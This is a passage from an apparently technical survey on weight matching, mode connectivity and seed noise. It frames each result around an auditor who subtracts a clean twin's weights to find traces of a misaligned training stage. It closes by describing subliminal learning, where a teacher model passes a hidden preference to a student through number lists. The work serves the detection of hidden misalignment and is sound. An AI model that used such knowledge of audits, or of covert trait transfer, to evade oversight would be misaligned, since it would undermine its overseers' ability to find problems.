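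Matching also pairs every unit of one model with a unit of the other, whether or not it has a counterpart. Theus and colleagues tried *soft permutations*, which can match one unit to a mixture of several, and often got better blends. This suggests that some correspondences are not one-to-one. But a soft permutation generally changes what the transformed model computes, so an auditor who used one would no longer be subtracting the original clean model.

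Even when the symmetry is exact, a low barrier does not determine which coordinates to use. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models is equivalent to transforming one and then applying a common change of coordinates to both. The common change cancels in every blend, so it doesn't affect the barrier, but it can change the weight difference. For example, multiplying both models' value matrices by 10 and dividing their output matrices by 10 leaves the function of every blend unchanged, but makes the difference between the value matrices ten times as large and the difference between the output matrices a tenth as large. For models from one branch point, the branch point's own coordinates are the natural choice, but separately trained models have no such reference.

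Matching can also spread a localised change over weights that training never touched. Take two matrices that differ in a single entry:

$$R_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation that brings $R_B$ closest to $R_A$ turns it by about 5.7 degrees and leaves the difference

$$R_BG-R_A\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.015&0.100\\0.100&-0.005\end{pmatrix}.$$

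The matching halved the squared difference, so it succeeded by its own standard. But the single change of 0.2 now appears as two changes of 0.1, one of them in a row that was identical in both matrices. True twins already share coordinates, so an auditor shouldn't rotate them to make them closer.

Learned matching may add weight differences of its own. In Li and Shen's 1B pair, the two models have perplexities of 17.7 and 17.6 on WikiText, and moving one tenth of the way from either model to the other lowers perplexity to about 13. Before matching, the same step raised it to more than 23. Moving a tenth of the way means adding a tenth of the weight difference, so after matching, the difference contains something that improves predictions on WikiText. The likely cause is the matching itself. For models of this size, the value-output transformations alone have more than eight million adjustable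 numbers, and Li and Shen tuned the transformations on about 400 million tokens of WikiText, counting repeats. Because the transformations cannot change either original model's function, any fit to the text can show up only in the blends, and so in the weight difference.

If an auditor's matching data included harmful requests, the same process could alter the part of the difference that matters most. Leaving those requests out would avoid tuning on them directly, but the difference might still not be meaningful for such requests.

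### The best case for matching

If the realigned model answers some prompt differently from the clean one, no exact symmetry can make their weights equal, because exact symmetries preserve what each model computes. Matching can still move the evidence to other entries of the weight difference or make it harder to find.

There is also evidence that matching finds real correspondences in some networks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) examined pairs of networks matched by permutation, along with pairs copied from a common checkpoint. As Ito and colleagues summarise it, each layer of the blended network produces the weighted average of what that layer produces in the originals:

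$$f_\ell\big(x;\lambda A+(1-\lambda)B\big)\approx\lambda f_\ell(x;A)+(1-\lambda)f_\ell(x;B).$$

This is a stronger result than a low barrier because it holds inside the network as well as at the output. It still doesn't prove that the units correspond, because wide networks that need no matching show a similar relation, with coefficients that shrink from layer to layer. According to Theus and colleagues, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) found that weight matching lines up the dominant singular directions, the input and output directions along which a matrix acts most strongly. An auditor might therefore have more success comparing those directions than comparing single entries.

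The most promising approach is to match the parents instead of their descendants. Find the transformation $\pi$ that matches the clean model's parent $Q$ to the realigned model's parent $P$, and then compute

$$(\theta_{\text{real}}-P)-\pi(\theta_{\text{clean}}-Q).$$

Neither parent has been through the misaligned stage, so the matching cannot adapt to it. The formula also removes the large difference between the parents, and errors in $\pi$ affect only the clean model's smaller fine-tuning change. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* gives this idea some support, since it found that one permutation could match two networks at every step of their training. Researchers also use matching to carry fine-tuning changes from one model to another. But the formula requires both parents, and an auditor who has the realigned model's parent could usually train a true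 clean twin from it. Matching would then be useful mainly when the auditor lacks the corrective stage's data or the computing power to repeat it.

Measuring seed noise requires several clean models in the same coordinates, which matching them in pairs may not provide. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* concludes that existing evidence supports only a separate permutation for each pair of networks, although barriers among three networks did fall as width increased. Matching $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C" therefore need not match $A$ to $C$. According to Theus and colleagues, weight matching is more consistent across pairs than permutations learned from the loss, which may overfit to one pair.

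Developers could make matching unnecessary by planning ahead. Bürgin and colleagues tested networks in which some weights have fixed random values that are the same in every training run. These values make each unit better suited to some roles than others, so separate runs tend to give it the same role. When the fixed values were large enough, averaging small image classifiers without matching worked fully in simple networks and partly in ResNets. However, large fixed weights limit which features a network can learn.

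## Copies that part ways during training

Two copies of a network start with identical weights, so their hidden units already match one to one. Further training can still separate the copies. Several experiments copy a network partway through training, train the copies further under slightly different conditions, and then check for a loss barrier between them. If the network has trained for a while before the split, the copies usually stay in the same *basin*, a region of low loss that straight lines can cross without a barrier. Exceptions include some fine-tuned language models.

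### Copying a network at step k

Frankle and colleagues called their procedure *instability analysis*:

1. Train a network from random weights for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the training images.
3. Blend the two final networks in 30 evenly spaced proportions and measure the classification error of each blend.
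4. Subtract the average error of the two final networks from the highest error on the line.

The result is the network's instability at step $k$. Frankle and colleagues called a network stable if its instability was below 2%, to allow for noise in the measurement. They averaged over three initialisations, with three runs for each.

Of the networks copied before any training, only LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, was stable. For the larger networks, the worst blend did no better than random guessing. Instability fell as $k$ grew, and all of the networks became stable long before the end of training. The table gives the results for test images. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

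| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | about 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5%) | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | 33% | 22% |

When a network becomes stable depends on the data used for the test. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than on test images, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the points Frankle and colleagues tried. An auditor who measures the barrier only on ordinary text could likewise miss a barrier that appears on harmful requests.

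Copies made later also have fewer steps left in which to diverge, which alone could explain the trend. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps whatever the value of $k$, restarting the learning-rate schedule (the planned changes in step size) each time. The instability was indistinguishable from before, so for these two networks the trend is caused by what the network has learned by step $k$. They did not run this control on the ImageNet networks.

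Stable copies can end up far apart. After training, the distance between two ResNet-20 copies made at step 2,000 was more than half the distance the network travels during its whole training. The same was true of VGG-16 copies made at step 1,000. The fraction was about half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. The distance between copies shrank in proportion to the logarithm of $k$, so each tenfold delay in copying reduced it by about the same amount, with no sudden drop when the barrier disappeared.

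Stable copies also did not agree more in their predictions. In the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, the number of images that two copies classified differently was generally about the same, no matter how late in training Frankle and colleagues made the copies. An auditor therefore cannot use the lack of a barrier between two twins to estimate seed noise in their weights or behaviour.

### Changing a single weight

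Different data orders push the copies apart at every step, so instability analysis cannot show how small a push is enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, replaced all of these pushes with a single one. They trained a network to step $t$, copied it, and changed the weights of one copy:

$$\theta_t' = \theta_t + \sigma\varepsilon.$$

Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order, with the same image alterations and software settings that remove hardware randomness. When Kwok and colleagues left out the perturbation, the two copies finished identical, so any final difference must have grown from $\sigma\varepsilon$. They scaled $\sigma$ to the size of the network's initial weights, so $\sigma=0.01$ is a change of about 1%. For the direction $\varepsilon$, they used either the gradient from one extra batch of images, a step that training might have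 taken, or random noise across the weights.

In ResNet-20, a perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier between the copies at the end. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed smaller and smaller fractions of the weights and found that changing one weight was enough. This change is well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. This sensitivity helps explain why Chang and colleagues could not reproduce a pretraining run from the same initial weights and data order.

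The same perturbations had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues applied them 0.5% of the way through training. The learning rate was then still rising from zero, in a warm-up that lasted for the first 2% of the steps. Halfway through training, only a perturbation of about 10% produced any barrier. Both kinds of perturbation produced high barriers at the start, but direction mattered later, when random noise had less effect than an extra gradient step.

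The 0.5% figure is compatible with the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for the same type of network, because a single perturbation is a much weaker test than a new data order, which perturbs the copies again at every step. Kwok and colleagues repeated the older procedure and confirmed that its barriers were at least as high as those from a single perturbation. The older figures are the better guide for an auditor, but even they may be too optimistic, because those copies saw the same data in a different order, while a realigned model also sees data that its clean twin never does.

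A longer warm-up made the networks more stable, as did making them wider and shallower. Combining these changes helped further, but a barrier remained when Kwok and colleagues perturbed the network at the very start of training. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, the kind of optimiser most language models are trained with, made training less stable.

### Reordered units or different functions

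If the copies differed only in the order of their units, matching would remove the barrier. Kwok and colleagues tried weight matching on the ResNet-20 copies, and it did not lower the barriers at all. Because weight matching does somewhat lower the barriers between networks that start from different random weights, they argue that the copies must have learned different functions. They concede that a better matching method might still succeed.

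This concession matters more for transformers. Weight matching also barely lowered the barrier between the Pythia models that Li and Shen compared, but learned rotations and rescalings then removed most of it. If weight matching fails, that is therefore weak evidence that two transformers differ in function.

Stronger evidence comes from Kwok and colleagues, who compared the activations of each network's last block using a version of CKA, a similarity measure that rotations don't affect. Copies with higher barriers had less similar activations, both in ResNets and in BERT, an early transformer that researchers fine-tune to classify text. This is only a correlation, and the activations of copies without a barrier also differed somewhat.

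For BERT and for vision transformers, weight matching never found a better order than the original one. It paired each unit with the same-numbered unit in the other copy, even where fine-tuning had produced a loss barrier between the two. This suggests that the units of fine-tuned transformers can stay in the same order despite such a barrier.

A small example shows how both can be true. Take a network with two hidden units,

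$$f(x)=u_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1x_1)+u_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2x_2),$$

and suppose that in the training data $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and positive, and the correct output is their common value. In the parent, all four weights are 0.5, so it outputs half the correct value. Fine-tuning takes copy $A$ to $w_1=u_1=1$ with the other two weights at zero, and copy $B$ to $w_2=u_2=1$ with the other two at zero. Both copies are now perfect on the training data. Their midpoint is the parent, which is wrong by half, so there is a barrier.

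Yet unit 1 only ever reads $x_1$, and unit 2 only ever reads $x_2$. Subtracting $B$ from $A$ gives $+1$ for both weights of unit 1 and $-1$ for both weights of unit 2. An auditor could then see that $A$ relies on $x_1$ and $B$ on $x_2$, a difference that no test on the training data would reveal. Swapping $B$'s units would remove the barrier, because the blended unit would then read the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$. But it would also pair a unit that reads $x_1$ with one that reads $x_2$, and make the weight difference harder to interpret.

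A barrier between true twins therefore suggests that they have learned to do the task differently. It doesn't prove that their units no longer correspond, and it is a poor reason to reorder them.

### Copies of a pretrained model

Most audits would begin from a pretrained model, which is well past the unstable early phase of training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important source of linear mode connectivity between language models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two usual routes to it, a shared early stretch of training and matching.

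Results from image classifiers mostly agree with this. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10. For perturbations of up to 1%, the barrier was zero to two decimal places, but the weights still moved apart. Near the start of fine-tuning, a perturbation of 0.001% led to a distance of 39.4 between the copies, and one a thousand times as large, 1%, led to a distance of 40.4. Delaying the perturbation until 10% of fine-tuning had passed reduced the distance only to about 38.

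In this setting, almost any cause of divergence produces about the same amount of seed noise, so making two training runs more alike would hardly reduce it. It may help more with language models, since fixing the seeds roughly halved the distance between Chang and colleagues' post-training runs.

The results on barriers are less reassuring for language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT with many saved checkpoints, starting from its checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. More pretraining did not always make the model more stable. The 2-million-step checkpoint gave the highest barriers on two of the five tasks, QNLI (deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question) and RTE (deciding whether one text follows from another).

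They found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, which they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. There was a similar hint in vision transformers, where a model given an extra round of ImageNet training before the experiment showed barriers about ten times as high as a model of the same size without it.

Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pretraining fits the model too closely to its pretraining data and makes it brittle. They support this by noting that the last MultiBERT checkpoint had the lowest accuracy on these tasks before fine-tuning. But both tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%, and no checkpoint was far from that. From earliest to last, the checkpoints scored 54%, 52% and 44% on QNLI and 53%, 53% and 47% on RTE. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the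 most accurate on both tasks. Its instability therefore remains unexplained. The fine-tuning results also average only two runs per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

An auditor cannot assume that copies fine-tuned from a heavily trained parent will have a low barrier between them. But these results don't mean that the auditor should branch the clean twin from an early pretraining checkpoint, because both copies in these experiments always came from the same checkpoint, and only the amount of training behind it varied. Within fine-tuning, later perturbations gave lower barriers for language models too, as expected.

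The distance between the copies does not reliably predict the barrier between them, so the copies still have to be blended to measure it. In ResNet-20, larger distances went with higher barriers. In BERT models, distance and barrier height had little or no relation on most tasks, so two copies could be far apart without a barrier or closer together with one. In OLMo, larger distances also went with higher barriers, so BERT may not be typical of language models in this respect.

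### Copies of BERT that generalise differently

A barrier between fine-tuned copies can coincide with a difference in behaviour that ordinary tests miss. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint on the same task and data. The copies differed only in random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer.

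One task was MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Juneja and colleagues took 100 copies from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). On ordinary MNLI examples the copies had similar accuracies, between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

But a model can do well on MNLI by answering yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The diagnostic dataset HANS contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The cat scared the dog". Some copies did fairly well on these pairs and others failed badly.

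Juneja and colleagues took the five best and the five worst copies on this test and blended them in pairs. They found little or no barrier between two good copies or between two bad ones, but a large barrier between a good copy and a bad one. This barrier appeared on ordinary MNLI examples, where both copies had performed well.

To sort all of the models into groups, they used a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The *convexity gap* is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models:

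$$\mathrm{CG}(A,B)=\sup_{\gamma,\beta\in[0,1]}\mathrm{BH}\big(\gamma A+(1-\gamma)B,\ \beta A+(1-\beta)B\big),$$

where BH is the ordinary barrier between two points. Suppose that the loss at five evenly spaced points from $A$ to $B$ is 0.40, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.40. The ordinary barrier is zero, because the loss never exceeds 0.40. The convexity gap is 0.15, the height of the ridge between the two dips. Trained networks often have a higher loss than blends near them, so a ridge of this kind can go unnoticed, and an auditor should look at the whole curve as well as its peak.

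The convexity gap divided the MNLI models into two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. Cluster membership predicted a model's HANS score much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the 100 copies by HANS score as essentially equivalent to dividing them by connectivity. However, the boundary is gradual, and models near it behave somewhat like those on the other side. Juneja and colleagues also found clusters for two other tasks, recognising duplicate questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

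Longer training did not generally bring the clusters together. In the duplicate-question task, some models near the boundary moved towards the larger cluster during fine-tuning, but models near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. Connections between models early in fine-tuning might therefore predict how the finished models will behave.

Because of the new output layer, the copies of BERT did not start with every weight in common, which complicates the comparison. This difference can't fully explain the barriers, since the MultiBERT copies of Kwok and colleagues started with the same output layer and still developed them. A realigned model and its clean twin would normally both keep the output layer they inherited, which removes this source of divergence.

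For an audit, the main danger is a false alarm. Suppose an auditor trains one clean twin, finds a barrier between it and the realigned model, and sees a large weight difference in the parts that handle word order. The misaligned stage might have caused this, but so might a different seed, if fine-tuning can lead to two different solutions. Several clean twins would help distinguish these causes. If barriers separate some of the twins, the auditor can compare the realigned model with the twins in its basin. If no clean twin shares its basin, the misaligned stage becomes a more plausible cause, although with few twins chance could still explain it.

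### Low-rank fine-tuning

BERT is small and old, so its split into two basins may not be typical of current models. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. The five versions of each size started from the same base model. They trained with LoRA on a compressed copy of the base and saved the results at intervals, up to five times the number of steps that gave the best validation loss.

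The average barrier between pairs of versions rose steadily with longer training but stayed below 0.35. If the loss is the usual one for language models, a barrier of 0.35 means the worst blend has about 42% higher perplexity than the originals, which is noticeable but far from a collapse. This figure may overstate the problem, because Kozodoi and colleagues subtract the average of the endpoint losses, and versions trained on code and on mathematics could easily have different losses on the same text.

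These versions were trained on entirely different subjects, so they resemble a realigned model and its twin more closely than copies that differ only in data order do. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that LoRA keeps models in their parent's basin because it restricts the change in each matrix to a few directions (16 in this case). They didn't fine-tune all the weights for comparison, so the cause could also lie in the models or the data. If they are right, twins trained with LoRA are less likely to end up in separate basins, though LoRA's random starting matrices add their own seed noise unless both twins share them.

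### Whether copies without a barrier stay together

Even with no barrier between them, two copies may not be free to wander back and forth, so any difference between them may last. There are two reasons to think so.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) studied how widely such copies spread by splitting many of them from one training run, late enough that their average performed better than the copies themselves. $P$ points span at most $P-1$ dimensions, just as three points lie in a plane, and the copies spanned all $P-1$. Even with 300 copies of LeNet, there was no sign that more copies would stop adding new directions.

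Seed noise is therefore hard to subtract. If an auditor trains ten clean twins, the twins differ from one another in at most nine independent directions. An eleventh would probably differ from them in a new one, so removing those nine directions from the difference with the realigned model would probably leave some seed noise behind. The auditor can use the twins to estimate how large seed noise is, and perhaps which layers it affects most, but not to identify which entries of the weight difference are noise.

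The other reason is that training may hold each copy in its own place even when the loss is flat. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a valley whose floor is level but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others. Let $y$ be the position along the floor and $x$ the position across it, with the loss

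$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2.$$

Along the floor, where $x=0$, the loss is zero everywhere, and $g(y)$ gives the steepness of the walls. The randomness of training keeps knocking the model a little way up the walls. If the noise has strength $T$, the average of $x^2$ settles at $T/g(y)$. The slope of $V$ along the valley then pushes the model with an average force of

$$-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,\langle x^2\rangle=-\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)},$$

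which is the force that a hill of height $\tfrac{T}{2}\ln g(y)$ would exert. (Di Carlo and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, which does not affect the argument.) The model drifts towards the wider parts of the valley although the floor is level. Physicists call such a force *entropic*, and it disappears when there is no noise.

In the long run, the chance of finding the model at $y$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. If the walls are four times as steep in the middle as at the ends, the model is half as likely to be in the middle. A neural network has many directions across the valley, and if twenty of them steepen by a factor of four, the chance halves twenty times, to about a millionth of its value at the ends. A model can therefore be very unlikely to be found in a region even when no loss barrier surrounds it.

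Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers. They joined separately trained networks by curved paths of low loss, and found that the curvature of the loss rose sharply in the middle of each path. They then placed a network partway along a path and continued its training, returning it to the path after every 15 steps. The network drifted back to the nearer end, in some cases even though the loss rose slightly on the way. It moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise drives the effect.

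They also repeated the forking experiment with ResNet-20, and with the deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The loss barrier between the copies shrank quickly as the split came later. A bump in curvature persisted for later splits, even where the loss along the line between the copies was nearly flat. This suggests that two copies can settle in separate places within what looks like a single basin.

If the same holds for language models, it could help an auditor. Corrective training would not necessarily bring a realigned model to its clean twin's final weights, even with no barrier between them, so part of the weight difference might survive. But Di Carlo and colleagues observed the drift only on curved paths between separately trained networks. For forked copies, they measured the curvature but did not test whether training pushes a model back to either end. A direct test would be to start from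 the midpoint between two fine-tuned twins, continue training, and see whether the model moves towards one of them.

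## Language models that share only part of their pretraining

Fine-tuned copies of a finished language model share all of its pretraining, but other pairs of models share only the beginning. Suppose harmful documents entered a model's training data halfway through pretraining, and the developer trains a clean twin from a checkpoint saved before then. The two models complete the second half of pretraining separately, so they have far more time to diverge than they would in a short fine-tune.

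### How much late branches disagree

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this drift in small transformers that read text one byte at a time. The models had between 0.8 and 170 million parameters, and a full training run used 200 bytes of web text per parameter. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a parent model and save it after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter, which is 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of the run.
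2. Start a branch from each checkpoint, using the saved weights and the optimiser's saved running averages of past gradients.
3. Train the parent and its branches to the end on the same remaining text, in different orders.
4. Compare each branch's predictions with the parent's. For reference, compare the parent with an independent model that started from different random weights and saw the text in another order.

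After a context $x$, each model gives a probability $q(y\mid x)$ to every possible next byte $y$. The disagreement between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$D(A,B)=-\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\sum_y\sqrt{q_A(y\mid x)\,q_B(y\mid x)}.$$

The disagreement is zero when the models make the same predictions. If $A$ gives two continuations 50% each and $B$ gives them 80% and 20%, the sum is about 0.949 and the disagreement about 0.053. The formula compares only the models' predictions, not their weights.

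Let $R$ be the disagreement between parent and branch as a share of the disagreement between independent models. If the models share the first $b$ bytes per parameter of a run of length $T$, the share that is lost roughly follows a power law:

$$1-R\approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Sharing the first half of training therefore removes about 63% of the disagreement. The table gives the measured values for the five larger models on held-out text.

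| Shared part of training | Disagreement kept, relative to independent models |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

Sharing initial weights does little to make models' predictions agree, since models that also shared the first 0.5% of training disagreed almost as much as independent ones. Different initial weights alone also cause most of the disagreement, which rose by only about 4% when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues changed the data order as well.

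The power law fails for twins that separate at the end of pretraining. At $b/T=1$ the two models are identical, but the law predicts that 14% of the disagreement remains. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point this out, and they also found signs that the branch point and the length of the run matter separately, not just through their ratio.

Each setting had only one parent and one branch, so chance could have affected individual values. At the smallest model size, the earliest branch disagreed with its parent slightly more than an independent model did.

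Model size matters too. Among the five larger models, those that shared 62.5% of training kept 25% of the disagreement at 2.7 million parameters and 38% at 170 million. If the fitted trends continued to seven billion parameters, models would keep about half, but that is a forty-fold extrapolation.

A shared history also doesn't set a firm limit on how much models disagree. In a test on four model sizes, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded the latest branch for predicting differently from its parent. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its usual level, or about 70% of the level for independent models. The branches also became worse at predicting text. Training that pushes two models towards different behaviour can therefore separate them much more than changing the data order does, and a misaligned stage might have this effect.

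### What the branches share in their weights

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also correlated the final weights of parent and branch entry by entry, without matching. In one version, they left out the embeddings, output layer and normalisation gains, because a few groups of large weights can dominate the result. In that version, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.22 for models that shared 0.5% of training, and 0.92 to 0.96 for those that shared 62.5%.

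Substituting the correlation for the cosine $c$ in $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ gives a distance between the latest branches and their parents of roughly 27% to 41% of the size of either model's weights. Two models that shared nearly two thirds of their training would therefore still be this far apart, only because they saw the remaining text in different orders.

The high correlation suggests that most hidden units kept their positions. The low correlation of the earliest branches could mean that their units settled into a different order or that the units learned different things.

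Pairs of models trained with low-rank additions (LoRA) from the 62.5% checkpoint disagreed 9% to 18% as much as independent models, and less than half as much as ordinary branches from the same checkpoint. The LoRA runs also used different optimiser settings, so low rank may not be the only cause. These figures cover only the models' predictions. LoRA's random starting matrices add seed noise to the weights.

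### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Whether models can be blended is a separate question from how much they disagree. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, tested this as part of a method for training language models cheaply. They trained one model on mixed text, made eight copies, and trained each copy on a different kind of text, such as legal documents or scientific papers. They then combined the copies in two ways. With $w_j$ for the weight given to copy $j$, these are

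$$\sum_j w_j\,p(y\mid x;\theta_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\Big(y\;\Big|\;x;\,\sum_j w_j\theta_j\Big).$$

The expression on the left is an ensemble. The one on the right averages the weights and makes a single prediction, so the models' weights must be in compatible coordinates.

To see how much the shared phase mattered, Li and colleagues also trained eight copies separately from the start, all with the same initial random weights. The ensemble still worked, but its perplexity was higher than when the copies shared the first half of training. With 1.3 billion parameters per copy, it was 13.3 instead of 13.0 on the eight kinds of training text, and 17.8 instead of 16.3 on new kinds. But when they averaged the weights of the separately trained copies, perplexity rose into the thousands. As with forked image classifiers, starting from identical weights was not enough to make averaging work.

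Sharing anywhere from 20% to 80% of training made little difference to the ensemble. Averaged weights worked best when the copies shared about 60–70% of training. On new kinds of text, the smallest model (125 million parameters) needed about 60% shared training to get near its best result, while a model with 350 million parameters needed about 40%.

These thresholds may make blending look easier than it is. The best averages gave more weight to the copies that suited the text, so they could be close to a single copy and far from the midpoint, where a loss barrier usually peaks. At 1.3 billion parameters, such an average had a perplexity of 13.4, only slightly better than the 13.8 of the most suitable copy alone.

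Averaging all eight copies equally is a harder test. After a shared phase of 50%, the averaged model had a perplexity of 18.0 at 1.3 billion parameters and 47.4 at 125 million, compared with 14.2 and 19.9 for an ordinary model trained on all the text. Even these figures do not measure a barrier directly, because seven of the eight copies had specialised in other kinds of text and may have predicted the test text badly before averaging.

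Li and colleagues also showed that every copy keeps knowledge from the shared phase. When they removed the copy that had specialised in one kind of text, the ensemble's perplexity on that text rose by an average of 9.4 if the shared phase had included all eight kinds, and by 11.9 if it had included only Wikipedia. For the same reason, subtracting one copy's weights from another's would not isolate anything harmful that both had learned before their branch point.

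### Continued pretraining on different subjects

In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) studied larger models that share most of their training. They started from checkpoints of OLMo 2, a later version of Ai2's model family, and continued pretraining separate copies on mathematics, general text, code or instructions. They trained some of the one-billion-parameter checkpoints themselves and took the longest-trained ones from Ai2. They then blended the weights of pairs of copies in steps of 10% and tested each blend on both copies' subjects.

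Their plots show test scores, not loss. One plots each blend's score on DROP, a reading test, against its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The *chord* is the straight line between the points for the two original copies. Suppose the mathematics copy scores 40 on GSM8K and 20 on DROP, and the instruction copy scores 10 and 50. The midpoint of the chord is then at 25 and 35. A blend that scores 20 and 30 lies below the chord. Compared with either copy, it loses 20 points on one test and gains only 10 on the other, but it still beats the weaker copy on each test.

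The table gives the results for blends of the mathematics copy with either the instruction copy or the general-text copy. The third column shows how much of each copy's total training the pair shared.

| Shared pretraining | Separate training | Shared part | Scores of the blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens (1B model) | 20 billion | 50% | below the chord |
| 400 billion (1B) | 20 billion | 95% | close to the chord |
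| 4 trillion (1B) | 20 billion | 99.5% | slightly above |
| 4 trillion (7B) | 20 billion | 99.5% | clearly above |
| 5 trillion (13B) | 10 billion | 99.8% | clearly above |

Borodin and colleagues conclude that blends improve with longer pretraining and larger models. But in the one-billion-parameter models, longer pretraining also increases the fraction of training that the copies share. One could separate the effects of length and shared fraction by starting again from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and training each copy for only one billion tokens, so that the pair shares 95% of its training. The data also differed, because the 400-billion-token run repeated a 100-billion-token sample about four times.

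Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuned copies of an older OLMo model could have higher barriers after longer pretraining, which seems to conflict with these results. But their copies learned the same task, while Borodin and colleagues trained theirs on different subjects and compared test scores. A blend can score well on a test even if its loss on ordinary text has risen, so an auditor should not take a test score above the chord as evidence that there is no barrier.

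Models trained on a mixture of two subjects did better than blends of two specialised copies at every size and length of pretraining that Borodin and colleagues compared.

### Where continued pretraining changes the weights

To see what the extra training did to each matrix, Borodin and colleagues also split it into $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are output and input directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the *singular values*, which give the strength of each pair of directions. Continued pretraining hardly changed the singular values, and putting the original ones back into a model trained on mathematics left its GSM8K accuracy the same, so the training had worked mainly by rotating the directions.

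This makes models with different coordinates harder to compare. Most of what the training changed was in the singular vectors, which can be compared only in common coordinates. An auditor could compare the singular values without matching the models first, because reordering or rotating a matrix leaves them unchanged, but would miss most of the training's effect.

Much of the change was also unnecessary for the new skill. For each matrix, Borodin and colleagues decomposed the difference between the trained copy and its parent into singular directions and removed the weakest. They could remove half of the directions from the 7B model and 70% from the 13B model with no measurable drop in GSM8K accuracy, but a smaller share from the 1B model. The removed part may include seed noise, but it could also affect abilities that GSM8K does not test.

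One of their experiments resembles a comparison with a clean twin. They wanted to know which attention heads mattered most for mathematics. A simple guess is that these are the heads that changed most during training on mathematics, but some heads change a lot whatever the subject. So they used the copy trained on general text as a reference and gave head $h$ the score

$$s_h=\operatorname{scale}\big(\|W_h^{\text{maths}}-W_h^{\text{parent}}\|\big)-\operatorname{scale}\big(\|W_h^{\text{text}}-W_h^{\text{parent}}\|\big),$$

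where $\operatorname{scale}$ stretches the values for each copy to run from 0 to 1. A head scores high if it changed more for mathematics than one would expect from training on ordinary text.

To test the ranking, they restored heads to their state in the parent, either from the highest score down or from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two accuracy curves. A larger gap means the ranking better separates important heads from unimportant ones. Subtracting the reference widened the gap from 5.2 to 11.0 for the 1B model and from 4.9 to 6.0 for the 7B model. In the 7B model, restoring about 15% of the heads raised GSM8K accuracy by up to 4%.

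The reference copy therefore helped locate the changes that mattered for the skill. But this method subtracts the sizes of two changes rather than the weights of two models, so the parent stays in the formula. It also needs heads that respond differently to different subjects. Borodin and colleagues found such heads after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, but after 20 billion tokens the changes were spread more evenly.

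### Passing on a preference through numbers

Another way to test for shared history is to look for *subliminal learning*, in which one model influences another through data that seems unrelated to the influence. A *teacher* model with some preference, such as a favourite animal, generates lists of numbers. A *student* model trained on those lists can pick up the preference, although the lists never mention animals. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues (2026) found no such transfer between models with different initial weights, which suggested that shared initialisation might be necessary.

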